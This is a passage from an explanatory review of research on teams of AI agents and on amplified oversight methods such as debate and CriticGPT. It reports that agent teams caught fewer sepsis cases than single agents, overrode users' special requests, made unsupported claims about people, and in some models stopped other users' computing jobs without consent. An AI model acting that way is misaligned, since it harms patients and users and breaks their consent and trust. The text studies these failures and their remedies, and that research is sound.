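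One job was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, and a missed case was fatal. The agents were told to make the program catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost per patient below $1,000. This was impossible, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Treating 27 of them, the fewest that would meet the first goal, and discharging everyone else would cost $1,445 per patient, so the agents had to decide which goal mattered more.

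Teams gave less weight to safety than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the strongest model tested, the team's detection rate for sepsis was about 59 percentage points lower than a single agent's, so the team missed 16 or 17 more patients out of 28. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and about 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

On a second job, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other models. A developer therefore can't predict a team's behaviour from the model's general ability or from results on one other task.

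Srinivasan and colleagues suspected diffusion of responsibility, in which each member leaves a problem to somebody else. They checked whether any agent in a run had tested the finished program, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. The table shows the percentage-point increase in sepsis cases caught by each arrangement over the basic team, before and after statistically adjusting for these three behaviours.

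| Arrangement | Gain over basic team | Gain after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| One agent alone | 24.1 | 3.9 |
| Team with group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| Team with both lead and document | 31.8 | 12.0 |

Most of the single agent's advantage disappears after the adjustment, which supports the explanation. But another copy of Claude labelled the behaviours knowing how each run had ended, which could have influenced its labels even though it had to quote evidence. In the news task, the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models.

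The safety lead was one of the eight programmers and had authority to change anyone's code if the whole program was unsafe. The safety document, which the manager wrote before dividing the work, seems to have made all the programmers more cautious. Using both the lead and the document was the most reliable remedy, although Opus 4.6 still fell 8 points short on the news task. Having the agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system. Telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for the system's safety did not reliably help either.

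The experiment is direct evidence against assuming that amplification preserves good behaviour. No member was malicious and nobody attacked the team, but its decisions differed greatly from those of one copy. However, the tasks forced a choice between two stated goals, so the teams that missed more patients also saved more money. The models were all versions of Claude that have since been replaced by newer ones.

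### Agents that serve different people

All the agents in those teams worked for the same client. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) gave each agent its own user and made the users share a limited resource. They compared these teams with a single agent that served every user, across 77 scenarios. The table gives results for three of the four settings, where team members could exchange messages.

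| Setting and measure (%) | Opus 5, one agent | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, one agent | Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared computing budget, share of best possible value | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
| Queue for software changes, share of best possible value | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
| Clinic, urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84.3 | 70.5 | 74.2 | 65.3 |

Some failures involved honesty and respect for other users, not only lost output. In the fourth setting, agents arranged group meals and trips, and one user made a special request, such as offering to pay more so that others could pay less. A single agent honoured the request about twice as often as a team did. In 65 to 77 per cent of team runs, depending on the model, at least one agent made a change that went against the request. Agents also made unsupported claims about people in 58 per cent of Opus 5's runs and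 53 per cent of Sonnet 5's. A copy of Claude identified these claims, but the researchers did not check its judgments against human ones.

In the shared computing budget scenario, GPT and Qwen agents stopped or cut back other users' jobs without consent an average of 3.9 to 7.1 times per run. Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually achieved more total value than those of the same scenario without it, so a developer who looked only at output might choose the worse-behaved team.

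Which remedy worked depended on the setting. Adding a leader told to rank jobs by value made teams of four and eight better than the single agent at sharing the computing budget. For group meals and trips, letting only a leader complete the order worked no better than rerunning the failed cases. Blocking the order until the agent placing it had read its messages did help. With this block, 73.1 per cent of previously failed Opus 5 runs honoured the request, compared with 45.5 per cent on a plain rerun.

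Copies that replace the staff of one laboratory would share an employer, so these results don't directly test the substitution argument. They are more relevant if many companies and individuals each run their own copies.

### Amplified oversight in 2025 and 2026

Dung and Mai know of no leading AI system trained by iterated amplification. They attribute this to the cost of having a person split up every task. Researchers are still actively studying the broader idea of using AI to help people judge AI, which Google DeepMind calls "amplified oversight".

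*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets an ambitious goal for judging an AI's output. The judgment should be as good as that of a person who understood all the reasons behind the output and had unlimited time to think about it. The paper's main example is a version of debate in which two copies of a model criticise each other's answers. This works only if each copy can see the other's mistakes and has learned to report them.

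Like Christiano, Shah and colleagues hope to reduce hard questions to ones that people can judge. They acknowledge that people may be systematically biased even on fairly simple questions, and suggest modelling these biases and correcting for them. They also treat good oversight as only part of training, because a model may still behave badly in situations unlike those it trained on. They would deliberately search for such situations and add them to the training. This addresses the weakness in the distillation step, but they don't expect it to remove that weakness entirely.

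The experimental results are mixed. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports that CriticGPT, an AI that finds faults in other AI outputs, did better than individual people, but a person working with it did no better than the AI alone. Debate helped only when the debaters had information that the judge lacked. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) still described the evidence as mixed.

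The CriticGPT result raises a concern about iterated amplification, which keeps a person in every team so that the team's answers continue to reflect what people want. If that person adds nothing to the quality of the answers, a developer in a hurry has a reason to leave them out. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* notes that all these methods ultimately depend on human judgment, which can fail, so keeping the person doesn't guarantee safety either.
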